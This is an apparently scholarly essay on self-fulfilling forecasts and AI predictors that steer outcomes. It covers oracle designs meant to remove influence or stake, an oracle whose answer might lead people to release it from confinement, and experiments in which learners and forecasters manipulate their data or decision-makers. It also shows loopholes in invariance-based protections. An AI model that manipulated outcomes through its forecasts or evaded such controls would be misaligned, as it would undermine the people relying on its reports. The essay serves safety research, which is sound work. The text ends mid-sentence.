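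Hieronymi (2026), in *Prediction and Decision*, gives a reason to distinguish predicting from deciding. Predicting that you will lose a match is different from deciding to throw it, even though both leave you with, in some sense, the same view of your future. A newspaper that prints 0.9 may likewise be predicting a run or bringing one about, and we can't tell which from the figure alone. *Varieties of Epistemic Freedom* argues that accounts of epistemic freedom based on a lack of constraint face serious problems, and that ignorance better explains why we seem free. While we deliberate, our evidence leaves open what we will decide. A program that hasn't finished calculating may also lack the information to predict its output, but the same is true of a pocket calculator, and we wouldn't call that agency.

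### Selectors with no preference

The view that choosing a self-fulfilling belief is an action fits the newspaper that picks, from the reports that would prove accurate, the one that leads to the fewest bank runs. The newspaper has a utility function, it compares the outcomes of the different reports, and its choice determines what happens to the bank. It also passes the adaptation test, provided the model includes the bank's survival.

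The verdict is less clear for a newspaper whose figure depends on where it starts or on a coin toss. Both newspapers can meet the epistemic constraint, and we can find a utility for each that makes its choice look optimal. The newspaper that always moves from 0.3 to 0.1 behaves as if it wanted calm, and the one that tosses a coin behaves as if it didn't care whether it printed 0.1 or 0.9. But FixDT describes how an agent with a given utility should choose, so a utility that we invent afterwards to fit a system's behavior doesn't show that the system chose anything. Demski also distinguishes FixDT from procedures that adjust a belief step by step until it settles. He expects an agent to search for fixed points exhaustively, or to use some other method that is sure to find one, so that it can choose among them.

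Velleman's account of intention separates the two newspapers. On his account, an agent with an intention believes that the outcome will follow from its own belief. The retrained newspaper has no such belief, because it only copies last year's frequency. Suppose the coin-tosser first works out that 0.1 and 0.9 would each come true if printed, and then tosses the coin. It then represents the run as a result of its own report, so it comes much closer to having an intention. The adaptation test counts neither newspaper as steering, because neither changes how it chooses when the light or the rescue policy changes.

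A defender of the broader view can reply that arbitrary choices are still choices. A walker who tosses a coin at a fork and goes left has acted, even if she had no reason to prefer either path. If an editor knew that 0.1 and 0.9 would both prove accurate, tossed a coin and printed 0.9, we would hold her responsible for the panic, and the forecast's accuracy would not excuse her. Heitzig's claim that any choice among self-consistent answers is an act has some force here, since neither the bank's condition nor the demand for accuracy required the newspaper to print 0.9.

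The best answer is that the walker's indifference depends on where the paths lead. If she learned that the left path ended at a cliff, she would put the coin away. The editor would presumably do the same if she learned that a run would cost her the newspaper. Both care about the outcomes and value them equally, so a change in the consequences would end their indifference. The coin-tossing program has no preferences, and it would go on printing 0.9 half the time whatever followed, unless someone rewrote it.

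Velleman gives some support to this answer in *The Possibility of Practical Reason*, where he argues that we can act for reasons only if action has a constitutive aim, which an action must achieve to succeed as an action. A forecast could have accuracy as its aim, but 0.1 and 0.9 achieve that aim equally well, so accuracy can't be the program's reason for printing one rather than the other, and the coin only causes the program to print one without giving it a reason to.

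This answer is convincing for the program but not for the newspaper. Someone decided to let a coin determine whether a bank would probably collapse, even though the program would have been just as accurate if it had printed 0.1 every time. If that person would have removed the coin on learning what a run would cost, the decision to use the coin passes the adaptation test, although the program's choice of figure doesn't.

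## Designs that remove the influence, the stake or the choice

A newspaper that doesn't want its forecasting program to determine whether a bank fails can test the program for steering or try to build one that can't steer. To steer, a program needs a report that influences something, a stake in that influence, and some choice over which figure to report. Researchers have proposed designs that remove each of these. Whether the resulting program still counts as an agent depends, as before, on which changes in the world would change its reports.

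### A forecast that earns a score only if nobody reads it

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, proposed the counterfactual oracle. After the oracle writes down its forecast, a random event determines whether anyone will see it. Usually the newspaper gives the oracle a score of zero, switches it off, and only then reads and prints the forecast. Occasionally there is an erasure, in which nobody ever sees the forecast p, and an automatic system waits for the outcome i and scores the forecast with a proper scoring rule S. If I is 1 for an erasure and 0 otherwise, the oracle's reward is I × S(p, i).

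The oracle can receive a reward only when nobody reads its report, so its best report is the probability of the outcome when the report is erased. Suppose banks suffer runs with probability 0.3 when the newspaper prints nothing. The oracle then reports 0.3 however depositors would react to a printed forecast, because their reactions don't affect its reward. It also reports 0.3 under both wirings of the light in the locked room.

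Armstrong and O'Rourke assumed a worst case in which the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent and at least one possible answer would lead people to release it from confinement. The oracle still gains nothing by giving that answer, because its score is already zero by the time anyone reads the answer.

Under the causal definition, this oracle is still an agent whose goal is its score, like the rain forecaster, because it would report differently under a different scoring rule. But its score doesn't depend on how the report affects depositors. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) notes that Everitt, Kumar and colleagues drew the design as a twin diagram, in which the world appears twice. In one copy, people read the report and it affects the run. The score comes from the other copy, where they don't read it. No chain of arrows leads from the report through a run to the score, so the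 oracle has no instrumental control incentive on the run.

The protection fails if anything that affects the score can respond to the report during an erasure. Suppose the machine that controls the light still reads p when depositors don't, and the oracle earns a logarithmic score for the run and the light together. Under wiring A, an honest report of 0.3 has an expected loss of 0.611 nats for the run and 0.693 for the light, or 1.304 in total. A report just above 0.6 raises the loss for the run to 0.795 but makes the light certain, which reduces its loss to zero, so an oracle that maximized its reward would choose that report. Under wiring B, the same oracle would report 0.3.

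Armstrong and O'Rourke warn of a subtler problem if the newspaper responds to an erasure by asking another oracle the same question and printing its answer. The original oracle then has to forecast a world in which people have read that answer. If the two oracles are copies that always give the same figure, that figure must satisfy f(p) = p, which brings back the choice among 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9.

Their other design, the low-bandwidth oracle, lets people read every answer but restricts the oracle to a short list of answers that its designers consider safe. This limits manipulation, but the oracle can still select among the listed answers. Armstrong and O'Rourke say the worst questions for such an oracle are those where it can make an unlikely possibility likely just by naming it. The bank run is close to that case, and a list containing only 0.1 and 0.9 wouldn't help the newspaper.

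### A forecast about a world without the forecast

Heitzig objects that a person who consults a counterfactual oracle knows they will read its answer, so the premise that nobody reads it is false. If the outcome depends on what the reader comes to believe, the answer describes a situation the reader isn't in. For example, when the newspaper prints the baseline of 0.3, the probability of a run is 0.246.

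Armstrong and O'Rourke's experiment has a larger gap. They trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies, using only forecasts that were erased before anyone saw them. If nobody saw the forecast, profits ranged from 0 to 25. If people did see it, a company earned 70% of the profit it would otherwise have made, plus 60% of the forecast. A company that would have earned 6 therefore earned 7.8 after a forecast of 6, and only a forecast of 10.5 would have come true. The network's error fell to zero on forecasts nobody saw, but not on those people did see. By their formula, every company earns 30% more than the forecast when people see it, so the mean squared error is about 19.

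Experienced readers might correct for the gap. Depositors who know that a printed 0.3 means 0.246 will react to 0.246, and if they keep correcting they arrive at 0.1, as a newspaper does when it retrains from 0.3. With a baseline of 0.7, the same reasoning would take them up to 0.9. The baseline and the readers' reasoning, rather than the oracle, now determine which self-consistent forecast they reach.

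The objection is weaker when the question is whether to act. A regulator deciding whether to step in needs to know how likely a run is if nobody is warned, and the right answer is 0.3. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* makes a similar point about using an oracle to identify future risks, where the best forecast is one that people read and then prevent from coming true.

The design also has practical drawbacks. The oracle learns only from erasures, so a newspaper that withholds one forecast in a hundred prints ninety-nine for every result it can learn from. The erased question also still needs an answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke point out that asking whether a medical treatment will work is useful only if someone tries the treatment after an erasure. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* proposes a version in which erasures happen only in the model world that the oracle uses for planning.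 The newspaper then never has to withhold a real forecast, but it also has no withheld forecasts against which to check the baseline. Hudson's joint scoring rules address the incentive differently, by scoring forecasters against one another.

### Training that gives the predictor no stake

A forecaster could also be free to influence depositors but have nothing to gain from it. This is the aim of the Scientist AI, a design from the research organisation LawZero. In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) treat agency as a combination of affordances (the means to act), goal-directedness and intelligence, each a matter of degree. They want to build a highly intelligent system with limited affordances and goals.

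The paper by Bengio and colleagues on a disinterested predictor, a preprint from July 2026, gives the formal argument. Their training target is the Bayesian posterior, the probabilities that result from updating a prior on a dataset. The dataset records most text as something that somebody claimed, so that the predictor learns to explain what people say and want instead of imitating them. Three rules are meant to keep any stake in the future out of training:

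- The dataset stays fixed throughout a training run. Developers who later observe what followed the predictor's forecasts may add those records only to a larger dataset for a new run.
- Nothing in training may reward, rank or select a predictor because of the consequences of deploying it. This forbids the contest between newspaper programs in different cities, and it forbids choosing among saved versions of a model by their errors after deployment.
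- The predictor treats a published forecast as an intervention. It learns to answer questions such as how likely a run is if the newspaper prints 0.9, and no learning signal passes back to it through the published figure.

Asking about interventions removes the ambiguity from the predictor's task. There is one correct probability of a bank run if the newspaper prints 0.9, and another correct answer if it prints 0.3. The predictor can therefore supply the whole reaction function, which gives the probability of a run for each printed forecast, without choosing a fixed point. It needs evidence about how people react, and Bengio and colleagues suggest creating small, artificial cases in which forecasts affect outcomes and adding the results to the dataset.

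A separate program, called the scaffold, decides what to publish. It looks for a figure q that meets a consistency constraint:

q = Q(y | x, do(report = q))

Q is the predictor's probability, y is the event and x is the information about the case. For the bank run, the constraint is f(q) = q. If no value of q satisfies this, the scaffold can publish the one that comes closest.

The predictor on its own should pass the test with the light. If someone rewires the light and a new dataset reflects the change, the predictor changes its estimate of the chance that the light comes on after a report of 0.9, but not its estimate of the chance of a run after that report. Its training counts as an agent only in the thin sense that least-squares fitting does, with a measure of fit as its goal.

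Training might still produce a harmful predictor by accident. Bengio and colleagues bound the probability of this by multiplying two quantities: the largest share of dangerous predictors among untrained ones with a similar loss, and the factor by which training could increase that share. They expect both to be small because serious harm would require many coordinated errors that training doesn't reward, but they acknowledge that nobody can compute either directly.

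### Mirror images of the future

A ban on certain training signals is a rule for developers. Consequence-invariance, the indifference to relabelled futures described earlier, is the corresponding property of the predictor's answers. Formally, a relabelling is an invertible map σ from possible worlds to possible worlds that preserves the past and the prior probability of every set of worlds. If σx and σy are the relabelled versions of x and y, the predictor is consequence-invariant when

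Q(σy | σx) = Q(y | x)

for every such σ and every question the predictor can answer in both forms. The posterior has this property for a simple reason. Its answer is the prior probability of x, y and the data together, divided by the prior probability of x and the data. The data lie in the past, so σ leaves them alone, and it preserves both probabilities in the fraction.

The same idea applies to a training objective, which is invariant if a predictor and its relabelled version always have the same loss. Suppose one of two equally accurate predictors had a lower loss because deploying it made heads more likely than tails. Swapping heads and tails should then give the other predictor the lower loss, but an invariant objective leaves both losses unchanged. So an invariant objective can't favour a predictor for making heads more likely.

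Bengio and colleagues illustrate the definition with a random walk. A marker starts at 0 on a number line and repeatedly moves one step left or right. Before each step, a forecaster publishes a probability that the marker will go right. If the forecast is between 0.25 and 0.75, the marker goes right with that probability, so every forecast in this range is self-consistent. A forecast outside the range has the same effect as the nearer limit. The forecaster could steer the marker to 5 and keep it near there by publishing 0.75 whenever the marker is below 5 and 0.25 whenever it is above, and each forecast would be accurate.

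The relabelling in this example is a mirror. It reverses every random draw and replaces every published figure q with 1 − q, which exchanges right and left throughout. The random draws are uniform and the example assumes a uniform prior over published figures, so the mirror preserves the prior. If z is the marker's position, an invariant predictor must satisfy

Q(right | z) = Q(left | −z) = 1 − Q(right | −z)

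Now let b(z) = Q(right | z) − ½ be the predictor's bias to the right. The equation says that b(−z) = −b(z), so the bias is an odd function, and b(0) = 0. Any pull towards 5 on one side has to come with an equal pull towards −5 on the other. The following constructed rules show what this allows, with the published probability of a step to the right at five positions:

| Rule | −8 | −3 | 0 | 3 | 8 | Is the bias odd? |
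|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head for 5 from everywhere | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.25 | no |
| Head for 5 or −5, whichever is on the same side of 0 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.25 | yes |
| Head for 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | yes |
| Move away from 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 | yes |

Steering the marker towards 5 from everywhere fails because it needs a bias to the right at both 3 and −3. Bengio and colleagues point out that this protection doesn't cover a target that is its own mirror image, so a predictor could steer the marker towards 0 and still pass. The marker would then spend about 93% of its time within two steps of 0, whereas an unbiased marker is typically about ten steps away after a hundred steps. Bengio and colleagues add that the strength of the protection depends on how many relabellings the predictor's limited range of questions can express, but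 they don't analyse this.

### Whether a preference for predictable futures gets through

The three rules with an odd bias also make the marker easier to predict. A step with probability 0.75 in one direction has an expected logarithmic loss of 0.562 nats, compared with 0.693 nats for an even chance. An event is as predictable as its opposite, so exchanging left and right can't reveal a preference for predictability. *Predictors as Agents* warned about this preference, but Bengio and colleagues don't examine it.

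But their definition covers every relabelling that preserves the prior, and some of these restrict the predictor more than the mirror does. One reverses only the random draw for the fourth step and the figures published for that step. The marker's position before the step stays the same, but it then moves in the opposite direction. This relabelling also preserves the uniform prior, so an invariant predictor must give left and right equal probability at the fourth step, wherever the marker is. The same argument applies to every other step, so together these relabellings exclude all four rules in the table, including the one that heads for 0.

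The argument needs a prior that treats the figures published for different steps as unrelated. A realistic prior might assume that one rule produces all of them. Reversing a single step would then break that assumption, and a biased rule might pass again. Bengio and colleagues mention an extreme case in a footnote, where the prior gives probability 1 to the system publishing a particular fixed point. The honest posterior then agrees with the prior and is consequence-invariant. If that fixed point is the most predictable one, the predictor would pass even though its published forecasts made the world more predictable. Bunthut's imagined machine, which makes its description of itself true whatever that description is, has the same structure.

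A cruder form of the preference also passes. A predictor could exaggerate, answering 0.9 whenever the posterior is 0.7 and 0.1 whenever it is 0.3. Relabelling a question doesn't change the posterior, so it doesn't change the exaggerated answer. If people tend to follow forecasts, the exaggeration makes outcomes more predictable. Only the training target prevents this, because the exaggerating predictor has a higher loss than the posterior.

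So the definition can fail to rule out a preference for predictable futures, partly because of the symmetry between labels, but mainly because it takes the prior's expectations about the system's own forecasts as given.

Consequence-invariant training is so hard to certify from a system's behaviour that Bengio and colleagues say they may eventually want a weaker requirement. They impose consequence invariance on training because an untrained predictor will almost certainly lack it. They also leave open exactly how the formal property relates to the plain ban on signals that depend on consequences.

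### The scaffold's choice

Even with an ideal predictor, the newspaper has to print a figure, and the consistency constraint allows 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. Bengio and colleagues leave the choice to the scaffold, under explicit criteria that people can audit. The criteria they accept include measures computed from the fixed dataset, how closely a figure meets the constraint, and the predicted risk of harm. Of these, only the risk of harm can distinguish between the three figures in the bank run, because the predictor's fit to the data doesn't depend on which one the newspaper prints, and all three meet the constraint exactly.

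The scaffold also has a guardrail that withholds a forecast if publishing it, rather than publishing nothing, would raise the log-odds of a specified harm by at least a set amount. The log-odds of a probability p are ln(p/(1 − p)). Suppose the harm is a bank run, which has a probability of 0.3 if the newspaper publishes nothing. Publishing 0.6 would raise the log-odds by 1.25, publishing 0.9 would raise them by 3.04, and publishing 0.1 would lower them. With a threshold of 1, the newspaper could print only the 0.1 forecast.

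Together, the predictor and this scaffold print 0.1 because of the effects of printing it. Suppose the harm to avoid is the bank's closure. The pair would print 0.9 under the policy that rescues only banks that have suffered runs, provided depositors didn't know about the policy. The pair therefore counts as an agent under the adaptation test, with the bank's survival as its goal, even though the predictor has no such goal. The arrangement is the same as the frozen predictor with a selection program, except that the program now ranks figures by harm instead of loss.

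Bengio and colleagues accept that a whole system may be agentic even when its predictor isn't. They want any agency to be in code that people can read, and the adaptation test gives them no reason to change that view. But the test counts against calling the newspaper's forecasts disinterested. A reader who learned that the newspaper always picks the calmest accurate figure would know something important about its forecasts and might react to them differently.

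### Reporting a range by a fixed rule

Heitzig, in another 2026 preprint, wants to remove the oracle's choice but keep its influence. He argues that people consult an oracle so that its answer will influence them. His oracle reports a set of probabilities, and a rule fixed in advance determines which set.

To state the rule, we need to consider how people react to reported sets as well as to single figures. Let f(C) be the probability of a run if the oracle reports the set C. Reporting the empty set means declining to answer, so f(∅) is the baseline. Requiring only that f(C) belong to C is too weak. The sets {0.1} and {0.9} both meet this requirement and have no figure in common, so there is no smallest answer, and someone would have to choose. The interval from 0 to 1 also meets it, but is useless because it excludes no probability.

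Heitzig asks for more. A reader who hears a range may settle on some part of it and act on that, so he requires that

C = { f(C′) : C′ ⊆ C }

The equation requires the answer, C, to contain exactly the probabilities that could result from a reader narrowing it. Its right-hand side is an operation that turns one set into another. A larger C has more subsets, so enlarging C never removes anything from the result. The Knaster–Tarski theorem guarantees that an operation of this kind has a smallest set that it leaves unchanged, called the least fixed point. The oracle reports this set. If nobody reacts to forecasts, it contains only the ordinary probability.

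The smallest set can have gaps. In Heitzig's startup example, where vague answers unsettle the founder, it contains everything from 0.10 to about 0.26 and scattered points up to 0.40. He therefore allows only intervals as answers to simple questions. He proves that the answer then runs from the baseline to the fixed point that a reader would reach by starting at the baseline and repeatedly correcting for the forecast's effect. The proof requires that the reaction function be continuous and never fall as the report rises, and that a range never produce a reaction outside those that the single figures in it would produce.

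The bank-run function meets the condition on single figures except below about 0.007, where it falls very slightly, but this doesn't affect the results here. If depositors also react to ranges as the proof requires, a baseline of 0.3 leads down to 0.1 and the oracle reports "between 0.1 and 0.3", while a baseline of 0.7 leads up to 0.9 and the oracle reports "between 0.7 and 0.9". The first range includes both the counterfactual oracle's answer and the figure its self-correcting readers would reach.

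The report still responds to the reaction function. If the middle fixed point fell from 0.6 to 0.2, the range for a baseline of 0.3 would change from 0.1–0.3 to 0.3–0.9, although 0.1 and 0.9 would remain accurate single reports. Any test that checks only for adaptation would give a false positive for agency when the fixed point moved in this way. The calculation never compares the consequences of two acceptable answers, so it does not select an answer for its effects. The range for a run stays the same if the light is rewired or if the rescue policy changes without the depositors' knowledge, so the adaptation test finds tracking but no steering.

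Heitzig suggests using his rule as a tie-break in the scaffold of Bengio and colleagues. The predictor would estimate reactions to hypothetical reports, and a search would work out the range. If this rule replaced the harm criterion, the adaptation test would no longer count the bank's survival as a goal of the pair. Heitzig notes that the fit is imperfect because the scaffold publishes a single output, while his oracle publishes a set.

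### What a fixed rule leaves open

Removing the choice makes the forecast less precise. In the earlier reversal, where low figures frighten depositors and high figures reassure them, the only accurate single figure would be about 0.489. But a reader who started from a baseline of 0.3 and kept correcting would swing further and further each way. If depositors react to ranges no more strongly than to single figures, the smallest acceptable interval is 0.1 to 0.9. The oracle would therefore tell the newspaper almost nothing, although an ordinary forecaster could report 0.489 and would have no choice to make.

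Someone also has to choose the rule. Heitzig's even-handed alternative is the smallest acceptable set that contains the baseline and every self-consistent figure. For the original bank-run function, the interval version of this set is 0.1 to 0.9, whether the baseline is 0.3 or 0.7. He leaves open which rule is better. A designer who picked the narrower rule because most banks have low baselines, and because a low range keeps depositors calm, would be steering the outcome through the design. An editor who received "between 0.1 and 0.3" and put only 0.1 in the headline would also be steering it, and Heitzig's condition would guarantee that the resulting risk stayed within the range.

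The baseline estimate is the weakest point. An estimate of 0.59 gives a range from 0.1 to 0.59, while an estimate of 0.61 gives one from 0.61 to 0.9. Under this rule, a system with any tendency to shade the estimate by two percentage points could decide whether depositors ran. Heitzig's safeguard is to grade the predicting network on accuracy alone, without letting any learning signal pass back through the search. But a newspaper that prints a forecast every day never observes what happens when it prints none, so it can't use its records to correct a wrong baseline. To find out how often runs happen without a forecast, it would have to withhold some forecasts at random, as the counterfactual oracle does.

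## Testing a forecaster by experiment

A newspaper that adopts one of these designs still needs to check that its program doesn't steer. A brief search of the literature found no experiment that applies the causal test to the choice among several self-consistent forecasts. But researchers have studied learners that could gain from influencing their own data, people who believe that an AI has predicted their choices, and language models whose forecasts set the price they are forecasting. These experiments provide most of what a proper test needs and show some pitfalls to avoid.

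### Learners that can quieten their own data

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, studied when a learner exploits the effect of its outputs on the data it sees later. They call an incentive for a behaviour present if the behaviour would improve the learner's performance, and revealed if a learner with enough capacity and training would pick up the behaviour more often than by chance. Changing the training method can reveal an incentive that was already present, even if the performance measure stays the same.

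Researchers have built tests so simple that a learner should pursue any incentive its training reveals. In one, the learner predicts two random numbers at each step. Both average zero, so zero is the most accurate prediction for each. But predicting more than 0.5 for the first number makes the second exactly zero at the next step. A prediction just over 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the expected squared error on the first number, and it removes the next step's error on the second, which would otherwise equal that number's variance. If that variance is 1, the false prediction reduces error by about four times as much as it adds.

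This resembles the example of the light in the locked room, because a forecast of one thing makes another easier to predict. But here the learner gains only by giving an inaccurate forecast, whereas in the light example the gain comes from choosing between two accurate ones.

Learners trained only by gradient steps passed the test. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which trains many learners at once and regularly overwrites the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. The learners often failed when the population was large. More frequent copying also made failure more common.

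The same pattern appeared in a game that a learner plays against its own previous move. Defecting earns half a point more than cooperating at the current step but lowers the next reward by a full point. The algorithm was set to count only the current reward, so it should always defect. It did so without an outer round of selection, but it often cooperated under population-based training, even when the copying took place after every step.

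Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action from experience, can produce the same result without selection. In 10 of 30 runs it came to cooperate most of the time, though only from a particular starting point. This happened because cooperation was correlated with good rewards. A learner that is cooperating now probably cooperated a moment ago, so it tends to receive good rewards when it cooperates. If its past moves stopped affecting its rewards, the correlation would disappear and it would defect. Its behaviour therefore depends on the consequences of its actions, although no part of the algorithm looks ahead.

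Krueger and colleagues also tried a remedy called context swapping, which moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step. Any benefit from a learner's effect on its surroundings then goes to the next learner to arrive. Cooperation fell to near its original level but still reached 20% in some small populations with very frequent copying.

Context swapping also serves as a rough version of the causal test. Throughout training, it changes what a learner's actions lead to for that learner, and the behaviour changes in response. The whole process of training and selection adapts, as it does with the newspaper programs that compete in different cities. But context swapping wouldn't stop the newspaper contest from rewarding influence, because a newspaper's forecast affects the outcome that determines its score, and the program benefits before anyone can move it elsewhere.

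Context swapping also failed in a more realistic simulation, where a recommender showed articles to ten types of user. Population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner, but it also changed users' interests more and narrowed the user base faster. The extra change appeared only among learners with accuracy above 60%, so a test on weak learners would have missed it. Context swapping had little effect on these changes. Krueger and colleagues think this is because the copies of the user base drift apart and come to need different recommendations.

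### One forecaster or two in competition

Hudson's joint scoring rules deal with a forecaster that advises a decision-maker by predicting what would follow each possible action. The decision-maker then picks one. Suppose one action gives a good result with probability 0.5 and another with probability 0.25. If a forecaster with a logarithmic score reports these probabilities honestly, the decision-maker takes the better action, and the forecaster's expected loss is 0.693 nats. If it claims that the better action has only a 0.2 chance of success, the decision-maker takes the worse one, whose result is easier to predict, and the expected loss falls to 0.562 nats. The lie goes undetected because the decision-maker never tries the better action.

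Hudson proposes asking at least two forecasters and giving each its own score minus the average score of the others. If both tell the same lie in the example, each scores zero. Suppose one switches to the honest 0.5, and the decision-maker acts on the most favourable prediction for each action. The decision-maker then takes the better action, on which the honest forecaster loses 0.693 nats and the liar 0.916, so the honest forecaster's final score is 0.223. A forecaster gains nothing by steering the decision-maker towards predictable results, because that would help both forecasters equally. Hudson proves that this scoring method leads to the best action and to honest predictions about it, assuming that all the forecasters know the true probabilities. He also proves that, among scoring rules that treat all outcomes alike, only zero-sum ones can achieve this.

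He tested the idea in a simulation with eight actions, eight outcomes and eight variables describing the situation. Training took account of how predictions changed the decision-maker's choice, which ordinary gradient training leaves out. A forecaster trained alone became the most accurate on the actions the decision-maker took. Its accuracy across all actions rose at first and then fell sharply, and the decision-maker's results stopped improving. Forecasters trained in competition improved on both measures, and the decision-maker's results kept rising. Competition could also undo manipulation a forecaster had already learned. When the competing predictions differed slightly, competition undid it faster and more completely than removing the forecaster's influence from the training signal did.

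The lone forecaster steered because Hudson built its influence into training, so the experiment doesn't show whether ordinary training would produce such a forecaster. Competition also changes the forecaster's goal but not the consequences of its predictions. The lone forecaster is most useful to the causal test as a known example of a system that steers.

The method could still help the newspaper if we treat each figure it might print as an action. Two forecasters would estimate the chance of a run after each figure, and the newspaper would score their estimates for the figure it printed against each other. Neither forecaster would have a stake in which figure the newspaper printed, but the editor would still have to choose among 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9.

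*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) gives a condition under which conditional forecasts don't influence what they predict. Given how people have reacted, the forecast must have no further effect on the outcome. A forecast of what follows each printed figure meets this condition if depositors see only that figure. A forecast of what follows a regulator's intervention doesn't meet it if depositors can also read the forecast.

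### A predictor that never changes

A rise in accuracy can look like a forecaster learning to exploit its influence, even if the forecaster does nothing new. In *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, Naito and Shirado (2026) gave 1,305 people versions of Newcomb's paradox, a puzzle about choosing after someone has predicted your choice. In the main task, Box A held $1. Box B held $3 if an AI had predicted that the participant would take only Box B, and nothing if it had predicted that they would take both. The contents were already fixed, so taking both boxes always paid $1 more. Yet 41% of participants took only Box B when they believed, falsely, that an AI had made the prediction, compared with 26% when a random wheel had filled the box.

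In the last study, 201 people played five rounds and saw the prediction after each choice. For half of them, the supposed AI always predicted that they would take Box B alone, and for the other half it always predicted that they would take both boxes. Its overall accuracy rose from 50.7% to 59.2%, although its predictions never changed. Almost all the improvement came from the group it predicted would take both boxes. By the last round, only 30.6% of that group took Box B alone, so the prediction was right for about 69% of them. In the other group it was right about half the time.

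Naito and Shirado describe this as a self-fulfilling prophecy, but ordinary learning from payoffs could explain much of it. When the AI always predicted two boxes, Box B was always empty, so anyone who took it alone earned nothing that round. People might have learned to take both boxes even if they had no opinion about AI. A comparison group facing a random device that always left Box B empty would have helped separate these explanations, but Naito and Shirado left out a random condition because they didn't think such a device could convey a lasting expectation.

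Either way, the predictor couldn't have adapted to anything. Accuracy can improve while the reports stay the same, so an experiment on steering has to measure how the reports change. The participants also changed their behaviour from round to round, which changed the reaction function, so a predictor that did change its answers might only have been tracking them. A simulated audience avoids this problem.

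### Language models that forecast each other

Two experiments have tested language models in settings with a known reaction function. In *Can Generative AI agents behave like humans?*, del Rio-Chanona, Pangallo and Hommes (2025) used language models to repeat a laboratory experiment in which six participants forecast a price for 50 rounds. Apart from a little noise, the average forecast, m, determines the price, which is 20/21 × (m + 3) in a market with positive feedback and 20/21 × (123 − m) in one with negative feedback. The researchers told each model in its instructions which kind of market it was in and that its earnings depended on accuracy.

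The models, versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from 2023, behaved broadly as people had. Prices swung back and forth and settled quickly under negative feedback, and approached equilibrium more slowly under positive feedback. This is unsurprising given the payoffs. If all six forecasters predict 70 in the positive market, the price is about 69.5 and they earn 99% of the maximum, so they have little reason to change their forecasts. The same forecasts in the negative market lead to a price of about 50.5 and earn them nothing.

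The models responded to a change in what their forecasts led to, but this was tracking. Both markets have a single fixed point, at 60, so the models never had more than one accurate forecast to choose from. The instructions and the price history also changed together, so it is hard to know which the models used.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *When Machines Meet Each Other*, asked 50 agents based on GPT-5 how many of them would take part in an activity at a given price. Each agent had its own value for taking part, from 0 to 49, and gained 0.25 or 0.75 for every other participant. The agents forecast too few participants at low prices and too many at high ones, and their forecasts stayed scattered. The forecasts moved closer to equilibrium when past rounds showed a steady trend, but not when they jumped about. The order of past results can evidently change a forecast, so an experimenter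 has to keep it the same across conditions.

Liu and colleagues compare each condition with a single equilibrium. Ten more expected participants attract at most seven or eight more, so the game can't support two very different forecasts. A small change would allow it to. If each other participant were worth 1.5 to an agent and the price were 55, a forecast that nobody would take part would come true, because no agent's own value is above 49, and so would a forecast that all 50 would take part. Running the same agents in this game could show which forecast they choose.

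### A bank run in software

Kenton and colleagues expect their method to be most useful where experiments are easy to run, as in software. Simulating the bank run and the light takes only a few lines of code. The experiment below is a proposal, and nobody has reported running it.

In each trial the forecaster gives a probability p for a run and a probability r for the light. The program draws a run with probability f(p), using the same reaction function as before, and operates the light under wiring A or B. In A, a report above 0.6 always turns the light on, and in B, a report of 0.6 or below does. The light doesn't affect the simulated depositors, so 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 stay accurate throughout.

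The forecaster can learn about the wiring in different ways, and the experiment compares three:

- **Retraining.** Developers train separate copies of a model under A and B, from the same starting weights, using only the results of past nights.
- **Information in the prompt.** A language model with fixed weights reads a table of depositors' reactions and a description of the wiring. The descriptions of A and B are identical except that "above 0.6" and "0.6 or below" change places.
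- **No information.** The same model gets the prompt without the description of the wiring.

With retraining, the program sometimes has to publish figures that the forecaster didn't choose. Otherwise, the forecaster may never get data on what follows a high figure. This needn't take long. Suppose the light was equally likely beforehand to be controlled by the figure or by a fair coin. If it comes on after each of seven high figures in a row, the chance that the coin controlled it is under 1%. In the arm without information, the model receives exactly the same text under A and B, so any difference beyond chance means that the software has leaked which condition applies.

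The main measurement is the selection difference, which is the proportion of reports above 0.6 under wiring A minus the proportion under wiring B. It is 1 for a forecaster that always picks the accurate report with the lowest loss, and 0 for one that retrains from 0.3. A forecaster that exaggerates would also have a selection difference of 1, because it would report about 0.973 in A and 0.055 in B, but it isn't choosing among accurate reports. To detect this, the experimenter should also count how many reports fall within 0.03 of a fixed point.

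The most important control is a sealed report. The prompt describes the same depositors and light, except that nobody will see the forecaster's figure. The program instead publishes 0.1 or 0.9, each with probability one half, and both the depositors and the machine respond to the published figure. The chance of a run is now 0.5 and the chance of the light is 0.75 under either wiring, so an accurate forecaster gives the same two answers for both wirings. If a forecaster's reported chance of a run still changes with the wiring, it is reacting to the description and not to anything its report could cause.

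### Forecasters with known answers

Before testing an unfamiliar model, the experimenter should run programs whose behaviour is already known. One searches the three accurate figures for the lowest total loss and should switch between 0.9 and 0.1. Another starts at 0.3, repeatedly corrects itself, and should print 0.1 every time. A third chooses by coin toss, to check that the analysis doesn't mistake noise for a difference.

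The retraining arm needs trained versions of both forecasters. Population-based training suits the one that should switch, provided some candidates start on each side of 0.6, because it compares the losses that whole candidates produce. Hudson's kind of training is less suitable, because small steps from 0.3 can't detect the light's sudden change at 0.6. For the forecaster that shouldn't switch, developers can use gradient training that treats outcomes as fixed.

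For a language model, the best comparison is the same model with explicit instructions. In one version, the instruction is to pick the accurate report with the lowest total loss. If the model still doesn't switch, it can't do the calculation or hasn't understood the set-up, so its steady report under neutral instructions is not evidence about its preferences. In another version, the instruction is to start at 0.3 and keep correcting. If the model switches in this version, something in the prompt other than the stated procedure is affecting it.

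### How many runs

The number of trials depends on how small a difference the experimenter wants to detect. For a conventional test with a 5% false-positive rate and an 80% chance of finding a real difference, each wiring needs about

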